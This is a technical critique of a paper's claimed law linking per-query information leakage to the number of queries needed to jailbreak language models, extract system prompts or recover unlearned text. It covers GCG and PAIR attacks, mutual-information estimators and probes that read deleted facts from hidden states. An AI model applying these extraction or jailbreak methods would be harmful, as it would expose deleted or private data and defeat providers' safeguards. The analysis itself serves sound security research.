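| Wrong 44.1% of the time | 0.01 | 99 | 255 | about 685 | 997 |
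| Reveal T once in 100 replies, otherwise nothing | 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 619 | 997 |

In every row the formula gives more queries than the attacker needs, and this is no accident. Let ρ be the overlap between the two reply distributions,

ρ = Σ √[p(z | yes) · p(z | no)],

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no reply can occur under both. A standard result, the Bhattacharyya bound, limits the error of the best guess after N independent replies to ½ρᴺ. With even odds, ρ is never more than 2⁻ᴵ. (Every yes-or-no channel is a mixture of channels that flip the answer with some probability r. For each of these the overlap is 2√[r(1 − r)], which is at most 1 − I ln 2, and averaging over the mixture preserves the inequality.) The error is therefore at most ½ · 2^(−N·I), so

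N = [log₂(1/ε) − 1] / I

replies, rounded up, are always enough. Kaneko and Baldwin's claim that an attacker can succeed with about log₂(1/ε)/I queries is therefore true for this kind of target, even though their proof of it fails. Their claim that no attacker can do better is false.

A correct minimum containing log(1/ε) does exist, with KL divergence in place of mutual information. Suppose the guess must be right with probability at least 1 − ε whichever value T has. Its distributions under "yes" and "no" must then differ by a KL divergence of at least (1 − 2ε) log₂[(1 − ε)/ε]. Processing the replies cannot create divergence, and each query adds at most D on average, so

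average N ≥ (1 − 2ε) log₂[(1 − ε)/ε] / D.

For the model that is wrong 11% of the time, the minimum is 4.2 queries, close to the 5.1 that Wald's test takes. The minimum also applies to attackers who adapt their prompts, if D is the largest divergence that any prompt produces in either direction and T is the only hidden variable that affects the replies.

### When each reply leaks very little

The proposed law is more accurate when leakage is weak. In *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, Liu and Li (2026) compare KL divergence (D) with mutual information (I) for a yes-or-no answer that a mechanism flips at random. They prove that D always exceeds four times I, and that the ratio approaches four as the answers approach pure noise. As the answers become more reliable, the ratio grows without limit. If the model's answer is wrong once in a million times, D is almost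 20 bits, while I is just under 1 bit.

The average length of Wald's test under weak random flips is therefore about log₂(1/ε)/(4I). Halving the leakage still doubles the number of queries, as Kaneko and Baldwin predict, but the number is only a quarter of theirs. An experiment could confirm this inverse relation between queries and leakage without supporting their constant. If the attacker instead fixes the number of queries in advance, the number needed approaches their formula from below as ε shrinks, but it is still almost a third lower at ε = 0.001.

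The factor of four depends on how a model leaks. The last row of the table has the same average leakage I as the row above it, but the leakage comes in rare replies that settle the question. One such reply provides unlimited evidence, so D is infinite and the attacker needs 100 queries on average instead of 255. A language model that usually refuses and occasionally prints the deleted text is closer to this case than to a slightly biased coin.

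*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) cites an earlier result with the same form as the proposed law. When the number of replies is fixed in advance and the odds are even, the number needed is, up to a constant factor, log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence (1 − ρ in the notation above). The result excludes very informative replies, such as those of the model that is always right. At even odds 1 − ρ lies between 0.69 I and I, so Kaneko and Baldwin's formula has the right order of magnitude in this setting. However, they wrongly state it as an exact minimum and extend it to every kind of target.

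Uneven odds change the answer much more. Suppose one model in a thousand still contains a deleted fact and states it in 1% of replies, while a clean model never states it. An attacker who wants a one in 10,000 overall chance of being wrong can ask 230 times and conclude that the fact is gone if it never appears. Because nearly all the models are clean, each reply leaks about 0.0001 bits on average, so the formula gives about 133,000 queries.

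If the odds are reversed, so that only one model in a thousand is clean, the same verdict takes 917 queries. The attacker needs more queries because they now have to establish that a fact is absent when it is nearly always present. Pensia and colleagues use two examples of this form to show that the log(1/ε) factor can vanish and that swapping the two hypotheses can change the count.

Their theorem covers uneven odds. Let α be the prior probability of the less likely answer. If the attacker's allowed error is between α/100 and α/4, and the replies are not too informative, the required number of independent replies is h(α)/I up to a constant factor, where h(α) is the entropy before the first query and I is the leakage. Fano's inequality suggests the same formula. For the deleted fact, it gives 114, within a factor of about two of the 230 queries. When the allowed error is α² or smaller, the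 required number again grows as log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence.

### Long secrets

For a target with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin first derive the usual Fano limit, (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. They then replace it with log₂(1/ε), which is valid when log₂(1/ε) is smaller. For the 16-digit number, this is true for any ε above roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the law holds in practice.

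The law gives a poor minimum, though. At ε = 0.1 and half a bit per query it gives 7 queries, while the Fano limit it came from gives 94. Because the replacement removes K, the law gives the same 7 queries for a four-digit PIN, a card number and a whole deleted book. It also exaggerates the effect of ε. Reducing the allowed failure rate from 10% to 0.1% nearly triples the law's figure, from 7 to 20, but raises Fano's only from 94 to 105. The attacker uses most of the queries to narrow down 10¹⁶ possibilities, and extra confidence takes comparatively few more.

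Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that a version of Wald's test for many hypotheses succeeds within log₂(1/ε)/I + O(log K) queries on average, where O(log K) is at most some constant times log K. Suppose no reply about the card number can carry more than 0.01 bits, whatever the attacker already believes. By Fano's inequality, the attacker then needs at least 4,684 queries at ε = 0.1. The first term of the claimed bound is 332 and log₂ K is 53, so the constant must be at least 82. At 0.001 bits per reply, it must be at least 819. The claim can hold only if the constant grows as the leakage falls, and the extra term would then have to be on the order of (log K)/I.

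That correction is still not enough, because positive leakage does not guarantee recovery. Suppose a model always reveals the first digit of the number and nothing else. It leaks 3.3 bits, so at ε = 0.1 the first term of the claimed ceiling is one query. But an attacker would never learn the other 15 digits, no matter how many times they repeated the prompt.

A valid ceiling therefore has to require that the replies distinguish every candidate from every other. If ρ is now the largest overlap between the reply distributions of any two candidates, the Bhattacharyya bound and a sum over the wrong candidates show that

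N = log₂(K/ε) / log₂(1/ρ)

independent replies are enough. Both the size of the secret and the error tolerance appear in this expression, and it becomes infinite when two candidates produce identical replies.

Liu and Li analyse a case in which recovery succeeds within a constant factor of the Fano limit. In their model, an attacker tries to identify one person among n. Several organisations each hold a different random yes-or-no attribute for every person, and each publishes the target's attribute after flipping it with a fixed probability. The attacker knows everyone's true attributes and picks the person whose attributes best match the published ones.

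They prove that the attacker fails if the number of answers is well below log n divided by the leakage per answer, and succeeds when it is somewhat more than twice that ratio. In simulations with populations of 100, 500 and 2,000, and 1,500 trials per setting, the attacker was right half the time when the number of answers was about 1.5 times the ratio. In these settings, the secret's size therefore determines the order of magnitude of the number of answers needed. The result assumes that each answer tests a new attribute, so it does not cover an attacker who repeats one prompt and learns about only part of the secret.

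### Quantities on a continuous scale

Kaneko and Baldwin extend the law to targets that can take any value in an interval, such as the probability that an unlearned model still answers a certain question correctly. For locating the target T within a distance r on a scale of length R, they use a version of Fano's inequality whose main term is (1 − ε) log₂(R/r). As ε goes to zero with R and r fixed, the expression approaches a constant, because the attacker needs only a finite amount of information to locate T with a given precision. Kaneko and Baldwin say that log₂(1/ε) becomes the dominant term in this limit, but the expression contains no such term.

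Their appendix obtains log(1/ε) differently, by setting r equal to ε times R. As ε shrinks, the attacker must then become more precise as well as more reliable, and log₂(1/ε) measures the precision in bits. This can give a reasonable lower bound on the number of queries, but the matching upper bound fails badly.

Suppose T is the model's probability of a correct answer, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, and each reply is either right or wrong. The first reply gives 0.28 bits of information about T. To locate T within 0.01 with 99% reliability, the formula gives 24 replies, but if T is near one half the attacker needs about 16,600. The standard error of a measured frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replies, so ten times the precision takes 100 times as many queries. Later replies add less information because they largely repeat what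 earlier ones established.

### No leakage at all

If the replies are independent of T, an attacker learns nothing about T from any number of them. A yes-or-no guess at even odds is still wrong half the time, and a guess at one of K values is still right with probability 1/K. Kaneko and Baldwin write in their introduction that an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries when I is close to zero. Their abstract describes the drop from 1/ε to log(1/ε) as a change from a quadratic to a logarithmic number of queries, although 1/ε is linear. They do not derive either rate.

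The claim also contradicts the proposed formula. Under the claim, an attack at ε = 0.001 can succeed after about 1,000 queries with no leakage. The formula gives 9,966 queries when each query leaks 0.001 bits, so leakage would make the attack take about ten times as many queries.

A rate of this kind does arise in trial and error, where the first success takes 1/s attempts on average if each attempt works with probability s. But s, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is different from ε, the chance that the whole attack fails. An attacker who guesses PINs at a terminal also learns whether each guess was right, which is leakage. The first guess at a random four-digit PIN yields about 0.0015 bits.

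Zero leakage has to hold for the replies together, not just for each one. Liu and Li give an example with two sources. One holds a random bit U, and the other holds U if the secret bit is 0 and the opposite of U if it is 1. Each source's bit looks like a fair coin toss alone, but comparing the two reveals the secret. If each source flips its answer 11% of the time, either answer alone still carries zero bits about the secret, while the pair carries 0.29 bits.

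The same would happen with a language model that returned an encryption key to one prompt and an encrypted record to another. Testing each prompt separately would give I = 0, yet two queries would expose the record, even if the attacker wrote both in advance. The theorem excludes both this model and the password example because it assumes that only T links the replies.

### Correct statements for each kind of target

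In the table, C is the largest capacity of any prompt, I is the leakage per reply at the attacker's initial beliefs, and ρ is the largest overlap between the reply distributions of any two values of T.

| Target | Minimum number of queries | Independent replies that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, even odds | [1 − h(ε)] / C | [log₂(1/ε) − 1] / I |
| Yes or no, with probability α for the less likely answer | [h(α) − h(ε)] / C | A constant times h(α)/I, if ε is between α/100 and α/4 and replies are not too informative |
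| One of K equally likely values | [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / C | log₂(K/ε) / log₂(1/ρ), if ρ is below 1 |
| A number on a scale of length R, within a distance r | [(1 − ε) log₂(R/2r) − 1] / C | No general formula; typically proportional to 1/r² |
| Any target, if all replies together are independent of it | Infinite, unless a blind guess already meets ε | None |

The right-hand column requires replies that are independent given T. Repeating a query to a language model produces such replies only if the model samples its output afresh each time. If the model always chooses the most likely token, a second identical query gives the attacker no new information. The attacker then has to find different prompts whose errors are unrelated, and measuring I on one prompt does not show whether such prompts exist.

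## The experiments that compared measured leakage with query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their law by attacking seven language models and comparing the number of queries each attack took with the estimated leakage per query. The law predicts that halving the leakage doubles the number of queries. On a log-log plot, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1, and the slopes they report for adaptive attacks are very close to that. But a slope near −1 also appears when an attacker learns nothing from the replies and keeps trying until one attempt works, so the experiments support the law much less than they seem to.

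### Rebuilding deleted Wikibooks articles

For the relearning attack, Kaneko and Baldwin used articles from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks in the training data of the OLMo 2 models. They kept only pages with a unique title and drew 1,000 title-article pairs each for training, development and testing. They made the models unlearn the article texts with belief-space rectification, a method that Kaneko had developed with Ayana Niwa and Kentaro Inui to improve models' reasoning. They repeated the sampling with four random seeds and averaged the results.

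The attacker had only the title and had to make the model reproduce the whole article. Each attack started from one of 20 handwritten prompts and could use up to 2,000 queries. It succeeded if a reply reached a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.80 to the original. The attacker never updated the model's weights, so the attack was prompt-only recovery, despite its name.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared three attack methods. The non-adaptive method has the target model paraphrase the prompt and ignores earlier replies. The other two are adaptive. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to the prompt and changes them one at a time to make the reply more likely to contain words of acceptance than words of refusal. PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal.

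The seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were three versions of OLMo 2 (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini (labeled GPT-4 in the paper). The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning, the answer with token log-probabilities, or all three. Kaneko and Baldwin ran the same comparison for two other attacks, jailbreaking and extracting hidden system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

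### The reported results

Kaneko and Baldwin report that, across the three attack types, an attacker who sees only the answer needs about a thousand queries. Seeing log-probabilities as well reduces this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduces it to a few dozen. The table gives the slopes for each model, averaged over the three attack types. The p-value is the probability of observing a slope at least this far from −1 if the true slope is −1.

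| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Smallest p-value of the three attack types | Slope, non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

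None of these numbers is specific to relearning. Kaneko and Baldwin plot the relearning results separately but do not give a separate slope or query count for them. They also report in their conclusion that the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak fell from thousands to tens, but the experiment was capped at 2,000 queries and could not have observed a median in the thousands. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, repeats "thousands" for attackers who see only the answer. The reported size of the improvement also varies. The results section gives roughly one order of magnitude for revealing both the reasoning and the log-probabilities, while the conclusion gives one to two orders for revealing either.

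Kaneko and Baldwin write that all seven models have p-values above 0.05, but DeepSeek-R1's is 0.039. One such value among so many regressions is unremarkable. The very high values are harder to explain. If the true slope were −1, the errors were estimated correctly, and the three tests for OLMo 2 7B were independent, all three p-values would be at least 0.978 only about once in 94,000 times. Either the column contains something other than the smallest of three p-values, or the regressions' standard errors are too large.

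The contrast with the non-adaptive attack is also weaker evidence than it looks. A non-adaptive attacker ignores the replies, so seeing more of them cannot help, and Kaneko and Baldwin note that this attack's results are the same with and without log-probabilities. One would expect a flat line from that design whether or not the law is true.

A further experiment varied how randomly the models choose their tokens. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. Nucleus sampling restricts the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The experiment lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and the threshold from 0.95 to 0.5, and averaged each result over the seven models. With less randomness, the estimated leakage fell and the attacks took more queries. The slopes stayed near −1 for all three attack types.

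Kaneko and Baldwin call this rise in queries exponential, but under their law the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage. They also say the points shift upward in parallel. If so, the same leakage corresponds to different query counts at different temperatures, and leakage alone does not predict the count.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from AI assistants, applies the formula with an assumed reference value of 1.5 bits per query and finds that its attack stays about equally effective at low temperatures.

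### Gaps in the description

According to the paper's setup section, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were used only for jailbreaks, but the plots and the table of slopes cover all three attack types for all seven models. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply an unlearning method to GPT-4o mini's weights, so it is unclear what a relearning result for that model could mean. The paper also calls DeepSeek-R1 a closed model, although DeepSeek has published its weights.

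Kaneko and Baldwin do not report how often the models could reproduce the articles before unlearning. Unlearning cannot remove an article that a model never memorised, and only the OLMo 2 models are known to have been trained on Wikibooks. They also include no retrained reference model, so readers cannot judge how much of a successful reconstruction came from memory that survived unlearning.

It is also unclear what they counted as a query. They describe GCG as testing every candidate token at each position. A modern vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so if each test counted as a query, the attack would reach the cap of 2,000 before it chose a single token. Either the candidate list was much shorter than the vocabulary or the count leaves out most of the tests. A provider would need to know which before using these results to cap the number of prompts.

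The reasoning condition may have changed the models' behaviour as well as what the attacker saw. Kaneko and Baldwin asked GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models to think step by step to obtain their reasoning. If the models did not receive that instruction in the answer-only condition, the instruction itself may have caused some of the fall in query counts. A clean comparison would have the models generate reasoning every time and hide it from some of the attackers.

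### A success label in place of the article

In Kaneko and Baldwin's theory of relearning, the target T is a hidden string with an enormous number of possible values. In their experiments, they estimated the mutual information between the reply and a success label, which records only whether the attack worked and so contains at most one bit of information.

Measured leakage about the label cannot be the same quantity as the information the replies reveal about the article. If each reply revealed at most one bit about the article, a few dozen replies would reveal at most a few dozen bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so that would be enough for only a short phrase. An attacker who rebuilds 80% of an article in a few dozen queries must have received far more information, nearly all of it in the reply that contained the article. Measured leakage about the label therefore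 cannot be used to tell whether the attack respected the Fano limit for the article's text.

The substitution also undermines one of the paper's practical recommendations. Kaneko and Baldwin write that keeping leakage below one bit per query forces attackers to use many queries. But leakage about a yes-or-no label is below one bit unless attacks succeed exactly half the time, so almost every system already meets this standard. Even a system that outputs the forbidden text in 90% of its replies leaks at most 0.47 bits per query about the label.

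In a jailbreak, the classifier judges only the reply, so once the reply is known, log-probabilities and visible reasoning add no information about the label. The true leakage about the label is therefore the same in all four disclosure settings, provided that the prompt and the model's answers are the same. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that revealing reasoning or log-probabilities adds about 0.5 bits per query. This is likely because the attacks succeeded more often, which raises the entropy of the label, or because the estimator detected success more easily from the richer input.

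For relearning, the label depends on both the original article and the reply, so someone who sees only the reply may not know whether the attempt succeeded. Extra signals could then carry some information about the label, though the one-bit ceiling still applies.

### Three estimates that can be too low

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated leakage with a neural network called a critic, which assigns a score to each pair of reply and label. Some pairs are real, and in others the labels have been shuffled. If the critic can learn to score real pairs higher, the replies carry information about the labels. For any scoring function f, the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives

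I(Z;T) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f],

in natural units, where E_real and E_shuffled are averages over the real and the shuffled pairs. MINE, one of their three estimators, trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. NWJ uses a similar bound,

I(Z;T) ≥ E_real[f] − E_shuffled[e^f] + 1,

which is looser for the same critic, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows. InfoNCE has the critic identify the real partner of a reply among the other labels in a batch.

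All three methods work poorly when there is a lot of information to measure. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) finds that NWJ estimates vary widely when the information is large and the batch is small, and that an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. Kaneko and Baldwin used batches of 32, which limits InfoNCE to 5 bits. That is enough for a success label, but it would hide most of the leakage from a model that printed the whole 16-digit number. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) calculates that MINE and NWJ need a batch size that grows exponentially with the information to keep their variance roughly constant. For the full 53 bits of the number, the batch would need on the order of 10¹⁶ examples.

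A better estimator would not remove the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any underlying distribution, then the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 1,000 samples, that is 27 bits. Certifying all 53 bits of the card number would take about 8 million samples, and a leak of hundreds of bits would be impractical to certify.

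This is because a sample can easily miss rare events. McAllester and Stratos first prove a related limit for the KL divergence of P from Q. They mix a small amount of P into Q, so that each draw has a 1/N chance of coming from P. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N, but at least a quarter of the time, all N draws from the mixture come from Q. A method that must be right about the mixture therefore cannot confidently report that the divergence of P from Q is above ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

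These limits hardly matter for a one-bit label, so they do not invalidate Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates. But they do mean that the same method could not simply be applied to the hidden article. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, which works better for large values but guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

A lower bound on leakage creates a more serious problem for a provider, because it can make the query limit too high. Suppose a model leaks 0.5 bits per query about the 16-digit number, but the estimator detects only 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the Fano limit calculated from the estimate is 469 queries, although the valid limit is only 94. A provider who relied on the estimate could allow several times too many queries. Kaneko and Baldwin call their choice of the largest of the three estimates conservative, and MBZUAI also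 uses the word while conceding that the estimates are approximations. A low estimate is conservative for proving that a leak exists, but a provider needs an upper bound on leakage to prove that a cap is safe.

Taking the largest of three estimates does not reliably fix this. The largest of three true lower bounds is still a lower bound, but these are noisy estimates from limited data, and picking the largest favours upward errors. The final figure can therefore be above or below the true leakage.

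The critic may also have had little to learn from. It consisted of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, with its original weights frozen and two new layers on top. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, fewer than many articles or reasoning traces contain, and the paper does not explain how the critic handled longer replies. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the critic trains on one reply for each of 1,000 articles, its training data will contain about one success. Rare leaks pose the same problem in any audit. If a model prints the card number once in a thousand replies, 1,000 test replies have a 37% chance of not including it, and the audit will then measure no leakage.

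### Waiting for the first success

For jailbreaks, the reply determines whether the attack worked, so the leakage I about the label equals h(p), the entropy of the success rate p. Counting successes is enough to calculate it, without a neural network. For relearning, the same holds for any single article, because the article is then fixed.

Suppose that an attacker makes independent attempts, each with the same success rate p, and learns nothing from them. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. To succeed with probability 1 − ε, the attacker needs about ln(1/ε)/p attempts when p is small. The leakage also depends on p, so plotting it against the number of attempts produces a falling line even though the attacker never uses any leaked information.

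| Success rate p | Leakage h(p), in bits | Average attempts | Attempts for a 90% chance | log₂(1/ε)/I at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 | 2,302 | 292 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 100 | 230 | 42 |
| 3% | 0.194 | 33 | 76 | 18 |

The average numbers of attempts in this table are close to the reported thousand, hundred and few dozen. This match is weak evidence, because suitable values of p can reproduce any set of counts. The slope is more informative because it does not depend on choosing p separately for each condition. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the leakage falls by a factor of 7.1 and the number of attempts rises by a factor of 10, which gives a slope of about −1.2.

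That is steeper than the reported −0.97 to −1.03, but the cap on queries would flatten the line. If Kaneko and Baldwin counted each failed attack as 2,000 queries, a success rate of 0.1% would give an average of 865 instead of 1,000, and the slope between 1% and 0.1% would be −1.10. Between success rates of 3% and 0.03%, it would be −0.98, inside the reported range. The rival account can therefore match the data if the cap is included, but Kaneko and Baldwin do not say how they treated failed attacks, so this is only a possible explanation.

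Trial and error can also explain why no adaptive attack fell below Kaneko and Baldwin's theoretical minimum. With I equal to h(p), the number of attempts needed is at least log₂(1/ε)/I whenever p is at most one half, and in the table it is four to eight times that amount. An attacker who learns nothing from the replies would therefore produce points above the line for the theoretical minimum and nearly parallel to it, which is how Kaneko and Baldwin describe their results. They do not state the value of ε, which sets the height of the line, so the points' distance from the line does not help to decide between the two explanations.

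The temperature results are also consistent with trial and error. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour its most likely tokens, which often makes an already unlikely successful reply even rarer. This lower success rate reduces h(p) and increases the number of attempts needed.

The account takes the success rate as given, so it does not explain why attackers who see log-probabilities or reasoning succeed sooner. The obvious explanation is that this feedback helps them write better prompts. If so, the success rate rises during the attack and the attempts are no longer identical. Extra disclosure may well be dangerous for this reason. The experiments are decent evidence of such an effect on these models, but they do not establish a law relating it to the number of bits leaked.

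If paraphrases were independent attempts with a fixed success rate, the non-adaptive slopes should also be near −1.2, but the measured slopes lie between −0.32 and 0.26. Differences between articles could explain this. Suppose half the articles can never be recovered, so that attacks on them always run to 2,000 queries, while each attempt on the others works 2% of the time. The average attack then takes 1,025 queries. If the success rate for the recoverable articles rises to 20%, the leakage calculated from the overall success rate rises almost sixfold, but the average attack still takes about 1,002 queries, so the slope is almost zero. Kaneko and Baldwin do not report success rates by article, so nobody can check this explanation from the published numbers.

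### An experiment that could tell them apart

The easiest check would use the existing data. Kaneko and Baldwin supplied their code with the NeurIPS version, so someone could rerun it and plot the number of queries against the success rate of individual attempts. If the estimated leakage did not improve the prediction of query counts once the success rate was known, trial and error would be enough to explain the query counts.

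In a stronger test, researchers would plant random numbers in the training data, unlearn them, and measure leakage about the numbers themselves. The attacker would submit a final guess based on all the replies, instead of winning as soon as one reply contains the answer. The researchers could then compare cases with equal leakage but different success rates.

Two artificial models illustrate the difference. One reveals the digit at a random position in the 16-digit number in each reply, along with the position. The other prints the whole number once in 16 replies and otherwise returns nothing. Both leak an average of 3.32 bits about the number per query.

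| Model | Leakage about the number | Leakage about single-reply success | Average queries to learn the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random digit per reply | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 54 |
| Whole number once in 16 replies | 3.32 bits | 0.34 bits | 16 |

Under Kaneko and Baldwin's success criterion, the one-digit model would count as perfectly safe, because no single reply comes close to the full number. But an attacker who writes down the digits gets all 16 after 54 queries on average. If unlearned language models leak in small pieces like this, leakage about the full number will predict recoveries that a success rate based on single replies cannot. If they leak mainly through rare complete answers, the success rate will predict the number of queries well, and measuring leakage in bits will add little.

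## What answers reveal and what only the weights contain

Kaneko and Baldwin measured leakage only in what a model returns. But a model can return almost nothing about a deleted text and still contain it. This matters once someone publishes the weights or sells access to fine-tuning. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) derived separate limits on how much an attacker can learn from the answers alone and from the weights.

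### One limit for answers and another for weights

Their argument applies the data-processing inequality along the path from the forget set F to the weights, which the developer has modified to remove its influence, and on to the model's answers A to a list of inputs. For a target T, which can be any fact about the forget set, this gives

I(T; A) ≤ I(F; A) ≤ I(F; W),

where W stands for the modified weights. On the left is the information the attacker obtains about the target. In the middle is everything the answers reveal about the forget set, and on the right everything the weights contain about it. Golatkar and colleagues studied image classifiers, and their attacker sees the numerical score for every class. An attacker who sees only the winning class learns no more than this.

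Comparing the model with a retrained reference model puts numbers on the chain. I(F; A) is the average KL divergence of the model's answers from the mix of answers over all possible forget sets. Replacing that mix with any other fixed distribution cannot lower the average, so using the reference model's answers gives an upper bound on I(F; A). A developer who has the resources to retrain can compute those answers.

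Their forgetting method moves the weights towards those of the reference and then adds random Gaussian noise. For this method the limit on the answers, in nats, is the average over forget sets and random seeds of

ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ + d.

Δ lists the differences between the two models' scores before noise is added. C is the covariance matrix of the reference's scores when its weights receive noise too, and it measures how far the noise moves each score and which scores move together. d accounts for any difference between the two models' score noise and is zero if there is none. If C′ is the unlearned model's covariance matrix and there are m scores, then d = tr(C′C⁻¹) − ln|C′C⁻¹| − m. (The paper's main text has a plus sign before the logarithm, but its proof has the correct minus.) The exact KL divergence is half the whole expression, so the limit is valid but twice as large as necessary.

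If a single score differs by 0.02 between the models and noise typically moves it by 0.05, the exact divergence is ½ × (0.02/0.05)² = 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. The limit becomes infinite as the noise shrinks to zero, so it gives no protection to an ordinary unlearned model.

Each further query adds entries to Δ and C. This usually raises the limit and cannot lower it, since the attacker could always ignore the extra answer. The rise is not proportional to the number of queries, because the developer draws the noise once and it stays in the weights, so sending the same input twice returns the same score and gives the attacker no new information.

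Querying a different input can raise the limit substantially. Suppose the two models agree exactly on a second input, so its score alone reveals nothing, but the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.95. The attacker can use the second score to cancel most of the noise in the first, which raises the limit from 0.12 to 1.18 bits.

A single carefully chosen input can reveal even more. Golatkar and colleagues warn that an attacker may find one whose score barely changes with the noise. If the noise moves the score by 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same difference of 0.02 between the models' scores can reveal up to 11.5 bits. Two models can therefore give very similar answers and still be easy to tell apart.

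The limit for the weights has the same form, with differences between weights in place of differences between scores. It is usually much larger, partly because the weights of a large network can change in many directions without changing any answer. A trace of the forget set along such a direction raises the limit for the weights but not the limit for answers. The limit for answers also assumes a list of inputs fixed in advance, so only the limit for the weights covers every adaptive attacker. The paper leaves open whether unlimited queries would always let an attacker work out the exact weights.

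Golatkar and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier on 500 images from five classes of either CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, or Lacuna-10, a set of faces. They then removed 25 of the images. At the same test error, the limit for one query was orders of magnitude below the limit for the weights. Adding more noise lowered both limits but made the classifier less accurate. Queries with the removed images had a higher limit than queries with other images.

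These results compare two upper limits, so they do not show how much more a real attacker would gain from the weights. The formula for answers treats the scores as a linear function of the weights, which is only approximately true of a neural network. The method needs memory that grows with the square of the number of retained examples, so the researchers did not claim that it would work on production models.

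### A secret that the output layer ignores

A language model's hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the text. The model computes this state at each step as a list of typically a few thousand numbers. An output layer multiplies the list by a matrix to give every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so moving the hidden state in a direction that only adds such a constant has no effect on the text.

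Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, build a theorem on this observation. They call a direction v ε-insensitive if one unit of movement along it changes every token's score by the same constant, give or take at most ε. (This ε is unrelated to the error tolerance.) Suppose a secret S shifts the hidden state R along v by an amount μ. For a sampled token Z after a context C, the theorem gives, in nats,

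I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ) and I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln[1 + N(μ)/τ²].

Here τ² is the variance of the noise along v, and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of how widely a continuous quantity spreads. Only the first limit contains ε. A developer can adjust the output layer to reduce the leakage in the text to zero while the hidden state keeps all its information.

The theorem assumes that the noise along v is Gaussian, and that this noise and the rest of the hidden state are independent of the secret and the context. These assumptions conflict with the paper's set-up, in which the context and fixed weights fully determine the hidden state, leaving no noise. The theorem makes sense if one fixes the prompt and considers many possible models, trained with different values of the secret. The deleted 16-digit number fits this reading, since the developer could have trained on any of 10¹⁶ numbers.

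The lower limit has another weakness. The entropy power of a quantity with separate possible values is zero, so for a card number or a yes-or-no fact the theorem guarantees only that the hidden state contains at least zero bits. The effect is real for such secrets all the same. Let a yes-or-no secret with even odds move the hidden state by +10 or −10 along v, with noise of about 1 and ε = 0.001:

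- Hidden state: the two cases lie 20 noise widths apart, so it holds practically the full 1 bit.
- One sampled token: at most 0.001² × 10² = 0.0001 nats, or 0.00014 bits.

By Fano's inequality, an attacker who keeps sampling this token needs at least 3,681 samples to identify the secret correctly 90% of the time. But someone who has the weights and knows the direction can read the secret from one hidden state.

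Much of this protection comes from the randomness of sampling. The secret changes the token scores by at most 0.01, which is hard to detect in sampled text but could be obvious in exact token probabilities. A different prompt might also produce a hidden state in which the secret lies along a direction that the output layer is sensitive to.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such hidden material by training probes on small open models from 2023 and 2024. A probe is a new output layer attached to one of the model's internal layers. They trained each probe to generate the deleted answers from the hidden states for 80% of the forget questions, then tested it on the other 20%. The material came from TOFU, MUSE-News (a benchmark of BBC articles) and WMDP (a set of questions about hazardous biology).

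On MUSE-News, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the deleted articles word for word, but the probes recovered substantial parts from several layers. One model was unlearned with NPO, which lowers the probability of the deleted answers relative to the original model. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, it answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005.

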